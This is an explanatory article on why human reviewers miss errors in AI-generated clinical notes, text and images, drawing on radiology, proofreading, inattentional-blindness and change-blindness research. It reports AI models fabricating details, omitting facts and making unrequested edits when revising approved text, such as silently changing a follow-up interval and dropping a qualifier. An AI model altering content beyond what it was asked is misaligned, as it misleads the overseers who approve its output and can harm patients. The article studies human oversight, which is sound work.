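# Which AI errors human reviewers miss, and how perception research explains them

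## What reviewers of AI output do, and how their misses are counted

Human reviewers check text, images or code from an AI system before anyone relies on it. Doctors sign clinical notes drafted by "AI scribes" (programs that turn a consultation into a written record), editors check summaries and quotations, and programmers read code that a model wrote. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Errors still get through. In May 2026, Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* described invented or misattributed quotations in a published book about AI and truth, and AI-drafted clinical notes that left out how long symptoms had lasted.

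A reviewer is a person who checks AI output and can correct, reject or approve it. A miss is an error that the reviewer passes, and a false alarm is correct material that the reviewer flags. Psychologists have studied misses for decades, mostly in people searching X-rays or proofreading, and their work can help predict which AI errors reviewers will miss.

### Where an error can get past

To catch an error, a reviewer has to look at the right place, notice something odd there, recognise it as wrong, look up the correct information, and act on the result. The review can fail at any of these steps. Their order can vary. For example, a reviewer who compares every figure with the source looks things up before noticing anything odd.

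*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar chain for the oversight of AI systems in general. The relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to detect it, interpret it correctly, and have the authority and skill to intervene. An intervention also has to be feasible in the time allowed. This chain also covers failures that have little to do with perception, such as a source document that is not on the reviewer's screen.

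The best evidence on where misses happen comes from radiology. Kundel, Nodine and Carmody recorded clinicians' eye movements as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules, and sorted the missed nodules by how the eyes had behaved. According to Wu and Wolfe's summary in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (2019), the clinicians never looked at about 30% of the nodules they missed, looked briefly at another 25%, and looked long or repeatedly at the remaining 45%. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* gives the cut-off between a brief and a long look as 600 milliseconds. So about 70% of the misses were look-but-fail-to-see errors, in which a person looks at the target but does not report it. The split between brief and long looks is less secure, because it treats a long look as a sign that the clinician registered something and then misjudged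 it.

*Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* (Shafto, 2015) separated finding errors in text from fixing them. Forty-eight adults corrected passages with errors that were either unmarked or printed in bold italics. They missed 39% of the unmarked errors but wrongly corrected only 7% of the marked ones, so they could nearly always fix an error once they knew where it was. That may not carry over to AI output. Shafto's errors were faults of spelling, grammar or sense, which a careful reader can often fix from the passage alone. An AI draft can be well written, coherent and false, and fixing it then requires looking up the facts, which is a hard step of its own.

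*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier experiments by whether they measured skepticism, verification or reliance, which roughly mean whether people doubted the output, checked it, or used it. Few studies of AI error measure all three. When an experiment records only reliance, its results don't distinguish readers who never doubted the output from those who doubted it but used it anyway.

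### Altered, invented and missing details

Research on language models commonly divides "hallucinations" into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which add content the source does not support (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025, *Plausibility as Failure*). Neither category covers what a model leaves out. For a reviewer, it makes more sense to sort errors by what is on the page, into altered details, fabrications (details with no basis in the source or the world) and omissions (things that should be in the output but are not).

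*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* has real cases of the first two. One AI summary reported a bedside examination as positive when it had been negative. Others included follow-up appointments with specialists who were not mentioned in the original note.

A made-up case shows all three kinds together. A doctor's own record of a visit reads:

> Maria Keller, 58. Dry cough for three weeks, no fever. Takes lisinopril 10 mg once a day for high blood pressure. Allergic to penicillin. Chest clear on both sides. Plan: stop lisinopril, start losartan 25 mg once a day, return in four weeks.

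From this an AI system drafts a note for the patient's file:

> Maria Keller, 58, reports three weeks of dry cough without fever. She takes lisinopril 10 mg once daily for high blood pressure. Her chest is clear on both sides. She will stop lisinopril and start losartan 50 mg once daily. She should return in four weeks, or sooner if she becomes short of breath.

The altered detail is the losartan dose, which changed from 25 mg to 50 mg. Both are ordinary doses, so the number doesn't look odd, and a reviewer can catch the error only by comparing the draft with the source. The fabrication is the advice to come back sooner if she becomes short of breath. The advice is sensible, and the doctor might half remember giving it. To reject it, a reviewer has to read the whole source and confirm that it contains nothing similar. The omission is the penicillin allergy. No passage in the draft corresponds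 to it, so a reviewer who reads only the draft has nothing to check.

Measured rates of hallucinations and omissions vary with who is counting. Asgari and colleagues, whose results appear in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences and found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. A 2026 evaluation of clinical summaries written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, listed in *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*, found a far wider gap: 2 of 100 summaries contained hallucinations and 25 contained omissions. But *One note in three* (2026), which counted 618 verified errors from three AI scribes in clinical use, found a much smaller share of omissions than earlier audits had. Its search turned up many suspected omissions, but the study's verification panel confirmed only 6.1% of them,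 compared with 24.6% of suspected fabrications. If the panel had confirmed both at the higher rate, omissions would have been the largest class of error. Reviewers can settle a suspected fabrication by searching the source, but for a suspected omission they must also judge what the note ought to contain, and people can reasonably differ on that.

### Planting errors on purpose

To calculate what share of errors reviewers catch, a researcher has to know how many errors there were, and in everyday work nobody knows. Researchers therefore usually plant known errors in the material. In a typical example from *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), a test of AI reviewers, "a 2.25× speed-up" in a paper's abstract becomes "a 2.5× speed-up", while the results section keeps the original figure. Researchers have also planted errors for human reviewers, including physicians.

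Planting errors takes some care when the material comes from a live AI. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a work-sample test in which candidates check an AI's draft. When the test's designers instructed the model to state a falsehood, it refused, and sometimes its explanation revealed the planted error. The designers now let the model reply normally and use separate code to insert the error afterwards.

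The method has two weaknesses. First, planted errors may differ from natural ones. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), human raters read 50 contradictions that a language model had inserted into scientific papers, and judged that 34% of them did not fit coherently with the neighbouring sentences. A poor fit gives reviewers a clue that a model's own errors usually lack, because the model wrote the wrong detail and the sentences around it together. Second, the detection rate depends on the mix of error types. Shafto's readers found and corrected 76% of spelling errors, 63% of grammar errors and 39% of errors of meaning, so they would have scored much higher in a study that planted mostly misspellings. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) notes that its list of error types may not match what occurs naturally in papers.

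The other weakness is that participants may expect the errors. Shafto put 24 errors into each passage of about 350 words, far more than a reader would meet in a clinical note, and told readers to look for them. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* uses a more realistic design that would also suit human reviewers. It spreads twelve errors over three copies of a paper and adds a fourth copy with none. Both weaknesses probably make planted errors easier to catch than natural ones, so a catch rate from such a study is better read as an upper limit than as an estimate of everyday performance. This does not apply when the planted errors are subtler than any a model would make.

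### Two reasons for the same miss

Reviewers can miss an error because they cannot tell it from correct material, or because they suspect it but want more evidence before speaking up. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people distinguish signal from noise, separates these two causes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed it as a framework for people who check AI output in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*.

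The theory assumes that each statement gives the reviewer some evidence that it is wrong. Wrong statements give more of this evidence on average than correct ones, but the two ranges overlap. The reviewer flags every statement for which the evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the two averages, and the criterion (c) is the position of the threshold. Both can be calculated from the hit rate (H), which is the share of errors that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate (F), which is the share of correct statements that the reviewer flags.

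d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of zero means the reviewer flags correct and incorrect statements equally often. A positive c means the reviewer wants strong evidence before flagging, and a negative c means the reviewer flags readily.

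Suppose that Ana and Ben each check the same 100 statements, of which 50 are wrong. Each catches 30 errors and misses 20.

| Reviewer | Errors flagged | Correct statements flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 2.31 | 0.90 |
| Ben | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 0.51 | 0.00 |

Ana can tell errors from correct statements rather well, but she misses 20 errors because she flags only what she is nearly sure is wrong. Ben can barely tell them apart. If Ana lowered her threshold to Ben's, she would catch about 88% of the errors and flag about 12% of the correct statements. Ben could also catch 88%, but only by flagging about 74% of the correct statements. Advice to be more suspicious would therefore help Ana, while Ben needs more knowledge or better access to the source.

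When there are few planted errors, a reviewer may well catch all or none of them, which makes z infinite. Peh and colleagues use a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of planted errors, so 8 out of 8 becomes 8.5 out of 9, or 94%. They correct false alarms the same way.

No single threshold is right for every job. The theory puts the best one at a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times better the evidence should fit an error than a correct statement before the reviewer flags it:

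β* = [P(correct) / P(error)] × [(V<sub>CR</sub> + C<sub>FA</sub>) / (V<sub>H</sub> + C<sub>M</sub>)]

V<sub>CR</sub> is the value of leaving correct material alone, V<sub>H</sub> the value of catching an error, C<sub>FA</sub> the cost of a false alarm, and C<sub>M</sub> the cost of a miss. The threshold rises as errors become rarer, because the first fraction grows, and falls as misses become more harmful, because the second shrinks. For Ana and Ben the first fraction is 1. If catching an error mattered ten times as much as sparing a correct statement, β* would be 0.1, and they should flag a statement even when the evidence favours "correct" by almost ten to one.

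*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experiment in which 290 participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone, some received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with AI help but without a recommendation. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but the criterion was 0.19 to 0.34 lower with recommendations than without any AI, so people accepted a theme on less evidence. The direction of this shift does not transfer to review, because a hit in this experiment meant finding a theme rather than catching an AI's mistake. However, a similar shift among reviewers would go undetected in a study that reported only accuracy.

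A catch rate on its own is weaker still, since a reviewer who flags every sentence catches every error. Peh and colleagues note that a test that scores only hits "rewards suspicion", and their remedy is to place true but surprising statements beside the errors. Many studies lack this control. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) ran AI reviewers on 100 planted errors and acknowledges that its results do not measure false positives. Shafto's accuracy scores are also catch rates, so the 39% for errors of meaning could reflect poor sensitivity, a reluctance to call an odd sentence wrong, or both.

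### Spotting an error and spotting a machine

Many studies have tested whether people can tell AI text from human text, and they usually find that people hardly can. This does not show how well people review AI output. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news fragments from 1,054 people, who rated on separate sliders whether a human or a machine had written each fragment and whether it was legitimate or fake. Ratings of authorship did not differ significantly between machine-written and human-written fragments (p = .38), but about 98% of the fragments were machine-written, so the comparison rests on very few human ones.

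That result concerns authorship. The researchers had checked the AI texts for factual consistency so that judgments of style would not be confused with the detection of hallucinations. A reviewer of the Keller note already knows that a machine wrote it, but knowing this doesn't help them find the wrong dose.

The data also show that people can be poor at telling where a text came from but still have some ability to tell whether it is real or fake. *Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports a companion study with 2,438 judgments. Participants identified the origin of truthful AI-written fragments only 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They judged the same kind of fragment to be real 65.8% of the time, and recognised fake AI-written fragments as fake 75.1% of the time. With "fake" as the signal, those pooled rates give a d′ of about 1.1, which is modest but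 well above zero. The task still differed from review because participants judged whole fragments with no source beside them, and nobody asked them to find one wrong detail in an otherwise accurate text.

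## Visible errors that nobody was looking for: inattentional blindness

Reviewers often check AI output for one thing. A hospital might ask one person to check that AI-drafted letters are polite and easy to read, and another to check that they follow its privacy rules. Both have every sentence in front of them, including any false ones. But people who concentrate on one task often fail to notice unexpected things in plain sight, which psychologists call inattentional blindness.

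The term comes from Mack and Rock's *Inattentional Blindness* (1998). Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*. People judged which arm of a briefly flashed cross was longer. After several rounds, another object appeared with the cross, and the experimenters asked people whether they had noticed it. In experiments of this kind, 25% to 75% of people typically miss the object. Mack and Rock concluded that there is no conscious perception without attention, but newer experiments cast doubt on this.

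*Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999) showed that people can miss much longer events. Viewers watched a film of two teams passing basketballs and counted the passes by the team in white. A woman in a gorilla suit walked into the scene, faced the camera, thumped her chest and left after nine seconds. Simons reports in Noba's *Failures of Awareness* that half the viewers missed her.

Many misses have other causes, so Hults and colleagues set three conditions for a test of inattentional blindness. The object must be entirely unexpected. People must be able to do their main task without noticing it. The researchers must ask directly whether people saw it, or record an action that clearly shows they did. Someone who knows an error may be present will give it some attention, so a miss needs a different explanation.

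### People notice what resembles their target

People's attentional set, meaning the features they are watching for, partly determines which unexpected things they notice. In a study by Most and colleagues, people tracked black shapes moving around a screen and ignored white ones. They noticed an unexpected dark grey object more often than a light grey one, and the pattern reversed when people tracked the white shapes.

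The effect can be large. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people counted how often squares of one colour, black or white, bounced off the edges of a display. When an extra shape crossed the screen, 29% missed it if it was the colour they were tracking, and 87% missed it if it was the other colour.

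Meaning affects what people notice, as colour does, which is important for text. *The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) cites experiments in which people noticed an unexpected object more often if it belonged to the same category as the things they were attending to, even when it looked different.

According to the abstract of *Gorillas in our midst*, people were also less likely to notice an unexpected object when the counting was harder, but its distance from where they were looking did not seem to matter. Later studies have found that distance does matter. Hults and colleagues describe one in which surgeons watched a video of an operation with a stray swab near the edge of the picture and a suture in the centre. Only 3 of 39 noticed the swab while counting instrument movements, compared with 16 of 34 who only watched. About 90% of each group noticed the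 suture. The two objects differed in more than position, so this result alone can't show whether distance matters.

### Radiologists, a gorilla and a tumour

Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) tested whether experts miss unexpected things in their own field. They gave 24 radiologists five lung CT scans, each with 100 to 500 images and an average of ten nodules, and asked them to find the nodules. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan, where it faded in and out over five images. Brady (2016) reports in *Error and discrepancy in radiology* that 20 of the 24 did not mention the gorilla, and that eye tracking showed 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

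Some later papers misstate this result. *Role of AI in diagnostic imaging error reduction* wrongly reports that all the radiologists looked at the gorilla, and understates its size as ten times that of a nodule. Whether they looked matters because a more thorough search might have helped the eight who never looked directly at the gorilla, but would probably have done little for the other 12, who made look-but-fail-to-see errors. Wu and Wolfe put the average time spent looking at the gorilla at about a third of a second, and think that its identity did not register. The radiologists were searching for something small, round and white, and the gorilla was large and dark.

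Several radiologists have objected that gorillas do not occur in lungs, so missing one is weak evidence that radiologists would miss a disease. Williams and colleagues responded to this objection by testing real abnormalities. Fifty radiologists marked lung nodules in a series of CT scans, the last of which also showed a breast mass 9.1 cm across and swollen lymph nodes. Afterwards the researchers asked them directly whether the last scan had shown signs of either. A second group of 30 radiologists viewed the same scan with a list of possible findings, including these two, and ticked those they saw.

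| Finding | Missed while marking nodules | Missed when it was on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Breast mass | 33 of 50 | 1 of 30 |
| Swollen lymph nodes | 15 of 50 | 3 of 30 |

None of the second group reported either finding in a normal scan, so they were not simply more willing to report findings. The mass was easy to see for anyone who had it in mind. More radiologists missed it than missed the lymph nodes, possibly because it lay outside the chest wall, where a person looking for lung nodules has little reason to look.

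The comparison is imperfect because the second group worked online, viewed only two scans and included a larger share of fully qualified radiologists. Hults and colleagues add that the scan had two unexpected findings, so noticing one may have prompted some radiologists to look for more. The list also named the exact abnormalities, so the result applies to people who know which error to look for. A general instruction, such as to look for any factual error, names only a broad category and may help much less. Wu and Wolfe describe a laboratory task in which people searched for three particular pictures and also for anything in three broad categories, such as animals or hats. They found the particular pictures easily but missed over 30% of the category items.

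In the first group, the radiologists who missed the mass had about as many years of practice as those who found it, and were about as good at finding nodules. Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues (2022) pooled 14 studies in *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* and found that 62% of novices and 56% of experts missed the unexpected item, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Individual studies have found differences in both directions. Experienced police officers missed a gun on a car's dashboard less often than trainees did. But in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) found that professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla hidden in a print. Robson and Tangen think the analysts missed it because they had learned to filter out what was irrelevant to the match. A clinician who reviews AI notes may likewise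 have learned which sentences usually matter and read the rest less carefully.

### A stray sentence in a medical report

Reading differs from searching a scan because a reader normally goes through the sentences in order and has to understand them. Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, tested whether doctors would still miss something unexpected in a written report. At hospital teaching conferences, 90 physicians, mostly residents, each read four typical radiology reports, with three minutes per report. They described any abnormalities, rated their seriousness and proposed a next step for the patient. The researchers gave them a false reason for the study and did not tell them that one report contained a sentence that did not belong there.

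The sentence appeared in the body of the report, between a remark about the bones and one about the spine. For 44 of the physicians, it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*: "Don't blink, don't even blink, blink and you're dead." For the other 46, it was a normal eye finding that is routine in a physical examination but doesn't belong in a radiology report: "The pupils were equal, round, and reactive to light."

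Thirty-three of 44 physicians (75%) caught the television quotation, but only 10 of 46 (22%) caught the eye examination. The published article's results section mistakenly gives both denominators as 43, the total number of physicians who caught either sentence. Its methods section and table also attach opposite labels to the two versions of the form. The percentages and the odds ratio of 10.8 fit only the table's labels and the group sizes of 44 and 46.

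This result may fit the work on attentional set, even though the physicians were thinking about medicine and more often missed the medical sentence. They were looking for abnormalities, and a normal eye examination resembles the many normal findings that a reader passes over while looking for an abnormal one. The television quotation did not resemble those findings. In the study by Most and colleagues, participants likewise tended to miss objects that looked like the ones they were ignoring. Kates and colleagues did not test this explanation.

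The researchers also did not track eye movements, so some physicians may have skipped the sentence about the eye examination. The television quotation gives a rough idea of how many, because it appeared in the same place and the two versions were assigned at random. Three quarters of the physicians who received the quotation marked it. If the other group read equally carefully, about three quarters of them read the eye examination sentence, and roughly half of the whole group read it without marking it. That estimate is too high if the quotation's strange wording drew the attention of physicians who would otherwise have skipped the line.

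It is also unclear how many of the physicians who did not mention the eye examination had noticed it. Kates and colleagues asked for abnormalities, and normal pupils are not an abnormality, so a physician could have seen the sentence, taken it for a harmless dictation mix-up and moved on. The researchers never asked directly who had seen it, so the study does not meet the third condition of Hults and colleagues. It also had no control group of physicians told to look for errors, like the group that Williams and colleagues gave a list of findings. In a pilot test, people helping with the study readily found the inserted text once they were told to look for it, but the article gives no numbers. The study therefore shows that physicians often let a misplaced medical sentence pass without comment, but not how often inattentional blindness was the reason.

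The result for the eye examination is the more useful of the two for AI review, because a language model that invents a detail in a clinical note is far more likely to write a plausible medical sentence than a line from a television programme. Brady describes a similar danger in reports with a standard layout, where a hurried clinician may read only the part that matches the original concern and miss an important finding elsewhere.

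### What this predicts for AI review

These findings suggest that a reviewer checking tone or policy compliance will miss many false facts, including some they would have recognised if they had been looking for them. Reviewers are likely to miss more false facts that fit the subject of the text, as the eye examination did, than ones that are plainly out of place.

Suppose the AI's draft about Maria Keller had also said "no history of high blood pressure" one sentence after naming the medicine she takes for it. A reviewer could see the contradiction without opening the doctor's record, but might still miss it while checking whether the draft was easy to read. Inattentional blindness does not explain why a reviewer would miss the wrong losartan dose, because nobody can spot that error from the draft alone.

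There is little direct evidence for this prediction. Kates and colleagues come nearest to testing it, but the reports in their study did not come from an AI, and their physicians were looking for medical abnormalities, not checking tone. A closer test would be to plant the same false facts in AI drafts, ask one group to check the tone and another to check the facts, and count misses and false alarms in each group. Those counts would show whether the narrow task lowers d′ or only raises the criterion.

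The effect may be weaker in AI review than in the gorilla studies, because most reviewers have heard that AI makes things up, so a false statement surprises them less than a gorilla surprised the radiologists. But expecting one kind of error may not help reviewers notice others. In 2010 Simons made a new version of the gorilla film for viewers who already knew about the gorilla. As he recounts in Smithsonian Magazine's *But Did You See the Gorilla?*, they watched for it so closely that they missed other unexpected events. Similarly, a reviewer warned about invented references could check every reference and miss a false date in the next sentence.

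A reviewer who is told to check both tone and facts expects errors and has to divide attention between two tasks. Hults and colleagues think this may involve different mental processes from noticing something unexpected. Tests of memory and attention predict fairly well how people perform when they divide their attention, but a meta-analysis of 38 articles found that such tests hardly predict who will notice something unexpected. Employers could therefore perhaps use these tests to select people who are good at checking two things at once, but probably not people who will notice errors that nobody asked them to look for.

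### Noticing something and saying so

Most of these studies rely on people to report what they noticed. Nartker and colleagues argue that this exaggerates how much people miss. Someone may have a vague impression of an extra object but answer "no" when asked whether they noticed anything, because they are unsure or worry that the experimenter will think they neglected the main task.

The researchers tested this in five experiments with about 25,000 people. The first repeated Mack and Rock's task with the cross and added a red line at one side of the display. Of the 374 people whose answers they analysed, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told these people that there had been a line and asked which side it was on. 64% chose the correct side, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In a larger experiment, even the 204 people who were highly confident they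 had noticed nothing did better than chance as a group.

The last experiment measured how reluctant people were to say "yes" when asked whether they had noticed something. An orange or green shape crossed the screen for five seconds while people counted the bounces of white squares. A quarter of the participants were shown no extra shape but answered the same questions, which gave the researchers a false-alarm rate. With the shape present, 71% said that they had noticed something, compared with 7% when it was absent. These rates give a d′ of 2.01 and a criterion of 0.45, so people could tell the two situations apart fairly well but wanted rather strong evidence before saying "yes". With the same d′ and a neutral criterion of zero, they would have missed about 16% of the shapes instead of 29%, so by this calculation nearly half of the misses came from caution. False alarms would have risen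 from 7% to 16%.

The people who denied noticing the shape retained very little information about it. Their d′ was 0.12 for its colour and 0.23 for its form, which corresponds to about 52% and 55% correct answers from a person with no preference for either option. They did no better than chance at saying which side it had been on. Each person saw only one critical trial, so these group results cannot show whether many people had a faint impression of the shape or a few saw it quite well but denied it. Nartker and colleagues accept that the remaining information might be unconscious, but they favour the view that inattention weakens awareness without abolishing it, which would contradict Mack and Rock.

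Such faint traces, which only slightly improve a guess, do little to help a reviewer catch an error. The participants learned that an extra object had been present and then chose between two answers, but a reviewer has to raise the error unprompted, find the sentence again and explain what is wrong with it.

The finding about caution matters more, because it means that some misses in these studies were failures to speak up. An experiment described by Hults and colleagues is consistent with this. Surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model head that contained a loose screw and a misplaced optic nerve. Only 4 of 32 said they had noticed anything unusual, but 13 reported at least one of the two when asked about specific findings. The more specific questions may also have prompted a few false reports, but nobody can tell how many without a comparison group that saw neither object.

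Telling a reviewer to pay closer attention would do little to prevent such misses. Even people who are sure they have seen something odd may not act on it. In the study by Kates and colleagues, 43 physicians marked the stray sentence. The form had a space for the next step, but only one of them wrote that they would contact the radiology department. Another wrote "ha, ha, ha" in the margin and drew a smiley face.

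## Altered details in documents and images: change blindness

After checking an AI draft, a reviewer often asks the model to revise it, perhaps to shorten it or soften its tone, and gets back a new version of the whole text. If the model also changed a date without being asked, the reviewer can catch this only by comparing the new version with the old one, on the page or from memory. People often fail to notice differences between two versions of a scene or text, which is called change blindness. Unlike inattentional blindness, it affects even people who know that a change is coming.

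### Why an interruption hides a change

In *To See or Not to See*, Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997) measured how long people took to find a change in a flickering picture. The screen showed a photograph twice, then an altered copy twice, and kept repeating this cycle. Each showing lasted 240 milliseconds and was followed by a grey blank of 80 milliseconds. Between the two versions, one object or area changed colour, moved or disappeared. Ten people looked at 48 pairs of pictures. They knew what kinds of change to expect, and pressed a key when they found the change.

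Five other people had briefly described each scene beforehand. The researchers called a part of the scene central if at least three of the five mentioned it, and marginal if none did. Viewers needed an average of 7.3 alternations (4.7 seconds) to find a change to a central part and 17.1 alternations (10.9 seconds) to find a change to a marginal one. A few changes took more than 50 seconds. When the researchers removed the blanks, viewers found the same changes after 1.4 alternations, or less than a second.

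According to Rensink and his co-authors, a sudden change with no blank before it creates a signal of movement at one spot, which draws attention there. A blank makes the whole picture flash at once, which swamps the local signal. Viewers then have to search the scene piece by piece, keeping each piece in mind across the blank, while the next image overwrites whatever they were not attending to. They start with the things that matter most to the scene, so they find central changes sooner. Size cannot explain this advantage, because the marginal changes were on average over 20% larger.

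Two further experiments tested whether people were slow to find the changes because they had too little time to memorise each picture or because the flicker made objects hard to see. Showing each version for 560 milliseconds without a break made little difference, although more time should have helped if memorising were the problem. Naming the changed object beforehand sped people up greatly, so the changes were plainly visible to anyone who attended to the right place. When the hint was always right, central changes no longer had a significant advantage.

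Changes are also hard to spot when two versions are side by side, because there is no movement to signal the change and the eyes have to travel between the versions. *A Three-Feature Model to Predict Colour Change Blindness* (Le Moan and Pedersen, 2019) includes a spot-the-difference puzzle in which one roof has a different colour, and reports that most people need at least 13 seconds to find the difference.

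People sometimes miss a change even in something they are attending to. Simons and Levin (1998), in *Failure to detect changes to people during a real-world interaction*, had an experimenter with a map ask 15 pedestrians on a university campus for directions. During each conversation, two people carried a door between the experimenter and the pedestrian. The door blocked the pedestrian's view for about a second while another experimenter took the first one's place. The two men differed in clothes, height and voice, but only 7 of the 15 pedestrians reported noticing the switch.

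All seven who noticed the switch were students of about the experimenters' age, and those who missed it were older. Simons and Levin suspected that people look closely at members of their own group and see others mainly as examples of a type. To test this, they dressed the experimenters as construction workers and repeated the switch with 12 students. Only 4 said they had noticed something unusual. Another 3 said they had noticed the switch when asked about it directly, but they could not describe any difference between the two men, so they probably had not. One student who missed the switch explained that she had seen him only as a construction worker.

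The samples are very small, and the students and older pedestrians may have differed in other ways. But the student's remark suggests how people can miss a change to something they have paid attention to. She had looked at the man and spoken to him, but she remembered a category that his replacement also fit. Similarly, a reviewer who remembers only that a report gave "a deadline in spring" could read a different spring date in the next version and not notice the change.

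### One changed word between two readings

In *Linguistic focus and good-enough representations* (2004), Sturt, Sanford and colleagues adapted the method to reading. People read a short passage, saw a blank screen and then read the passage again, sometimes with one word changed. One passage included the sentence "In fact, the man with the hat was arrested." On the second reading, "hat" could become "cap", which is close in meaning, or "dog", which is not.

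The researchers also varied linguistic focus, the emphasis that context gives to one part of a sentence. Context often does this by raising a question that the part answers. One version of the passage opened by saying that everybody wondered which man had got into trouble. This puts the man with the hat in focus, because the hat distinguishes him from the other men. Another version said that everybody wondered what was going on that night, which leaves the hat as a passing detail.

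Readers noticed the change from "hat" to "cap" more often when the phrase was in focus, but they usually noticed the change to "dog" whether it was in focus or not. Sturt and Sanford's group concluded that readers store a word's meaning only as precisely as they need to. Someone with no particular interest in the hat may remember it as some kind of headgear, and a cap fits that memory. Focus makes the memory more precise, so a cap no longer fits, while a dog doesn't fit either the vague memory or the precise one.

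A follow-up experiment recorded the eye movements of 32 students and used only changes that were close in meaning, such as "the seat by the exit" to "the seat by the door". Half of the passages did not change, so the results include false alarms.

| | Changes noticed | Changes reported where there were none | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word in focus | 78% | 16% | 1.8 |
| Word not in focus | 66% | 21% | 1.2 |

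The d′ values are approximate because they come from group averages, but they show that focus improved sensitivity and did not simply make people more willing to report a change. On the first reading, students looked at the critical word for about the same time whether or not it was in focus, so longer viewing does not explain the improvement.

On the second reading, readers' first look at a changed word lasted on average about 24 milliseconds longer than at an unchanged one. Focus did not reliably affect this difference, but readers looked at changed words more often than unchanged ones only when the word was in focus. The reading system apparently registered some changes that the reader did not follow up, much as people in the experiments by Nartker and colleagues retained faint traces of shapes they denied seeing.

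Focus does not always help readers notice changes. *Change detection*, which used pairs of sentences, found that people reading in a single language caught nearly all changes in every condition, even when "flower" became "rose". Focus did help bilingual readers who read the first sentence in English and the second in French. A reader who has just read one sentence may remember the exact word, so focus would add nothing. Focus probably helps more when the text or the wait between versions is long, since people then rely on a rougher memory.

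### When an AI revision changes an approved text

AI systems make changes that nobody requested. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 language models long series of editing tasks on documents from 52 professional fields. Even the best models then available had corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content by the end. Newer models may do better. VentureBeat's *Frontier AI models don't just delete document content, they rewrite it* highlights rewriting, which matters most here because a rewritten passage can read as smoothly as the original. Laban and colleagues measured the damage automatically, so their study does not show how much of it a human reviewer would have caught.

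Suppose Maria Keller's doctor has checked and approved this letter to her:

> Your cough is probably a side effect of lisinopril. We are therefore changing your medication. Please come back in four weeks.

The doctor asks the AI to make it friendlier, and receives this:

> Thank you for coming in, Maria. Your cough is a side effect of lisinopril, so we are changing your tablets. We look forward to seeing you again in six weeks.

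The model has dropped "probably" and changed the date of the next visit. The experiments suggest several reasons the doctor might miss both changes. No movement on the page draws attention to the altered words. The doctor asked for a new tone, so much of the wording is new, and the two unwanted changes are hidden among many wanted ones, much as the blank in the flicker experiment hid one change by making the whole picture flash. "Six weeks" is also close in meaning to "four weeks", so a doctor who remembers only that Keller is to return in a few weeks will find that the new letter matches that memory.

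A doctor who had hesitated over the interval, or who opened the new letter to check when Keller was coming back, would be more likely to notice the new figure. "Six months" would stand out more than "six weeks". The missing "probably" may be harder to notice, since the sentence is mainly about the cause of the cough, not how certain the doctor is. But dropping the word turns a suspicion into a diagnosis, and if the cough has another cause, Keller may wait too long before mentioning that it hasn't gone away.

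These are predictions, because the text experiments swapped one noun for another and did not alter figures or remove qualifiers. Their readers had some advantages over the doctor, because they knew that their task was to find changes, had only two or three sentences to remember and saw the second version almost at once. But the doctor knows the patient and chose the interval, and may remember it better than a student remembers a seat in an invented theatre. Researchers could test the predictions by planting changes in AI revisions of letters that doctors had approved, and including some revisions with no planted change to measure false alarms. With software that marks every difference between two versions, the doctor doesn't have to remember the first version, but still has to tell harmful changes from harmless ones.

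### Edited photographs: looking at the edit and judging it

An AI system can also alter part of a picture and leave the rest unchanged. Deng (2026), in *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, studied whether people look at such edits and whether they recognise them as edits. The online study had 59 participants and used 60 photographs. Each photograph had five versions, one unedited and four with an AI edit, and each participant saw only one version of each photograph. The edits were either small (5–10% of the picture) or large (25–40%), and either plausible or implausible. In one photograph, of a dog and a bed, the replacements were as follows.

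| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| Small edit | Dog becomes a cat | Dog becomes a toaster |
| Large edit | Bed becomes a leather ottoman | Bed becomes a surfboard |

Participants judged whether AI had modified each picture, while software used their webcams to estimate where they were looking. They never saw the original next to the edited version and could compare the picture only with their general knowledge of what such scenes look like, so missing an edit here is not change blindness in the strict sense.

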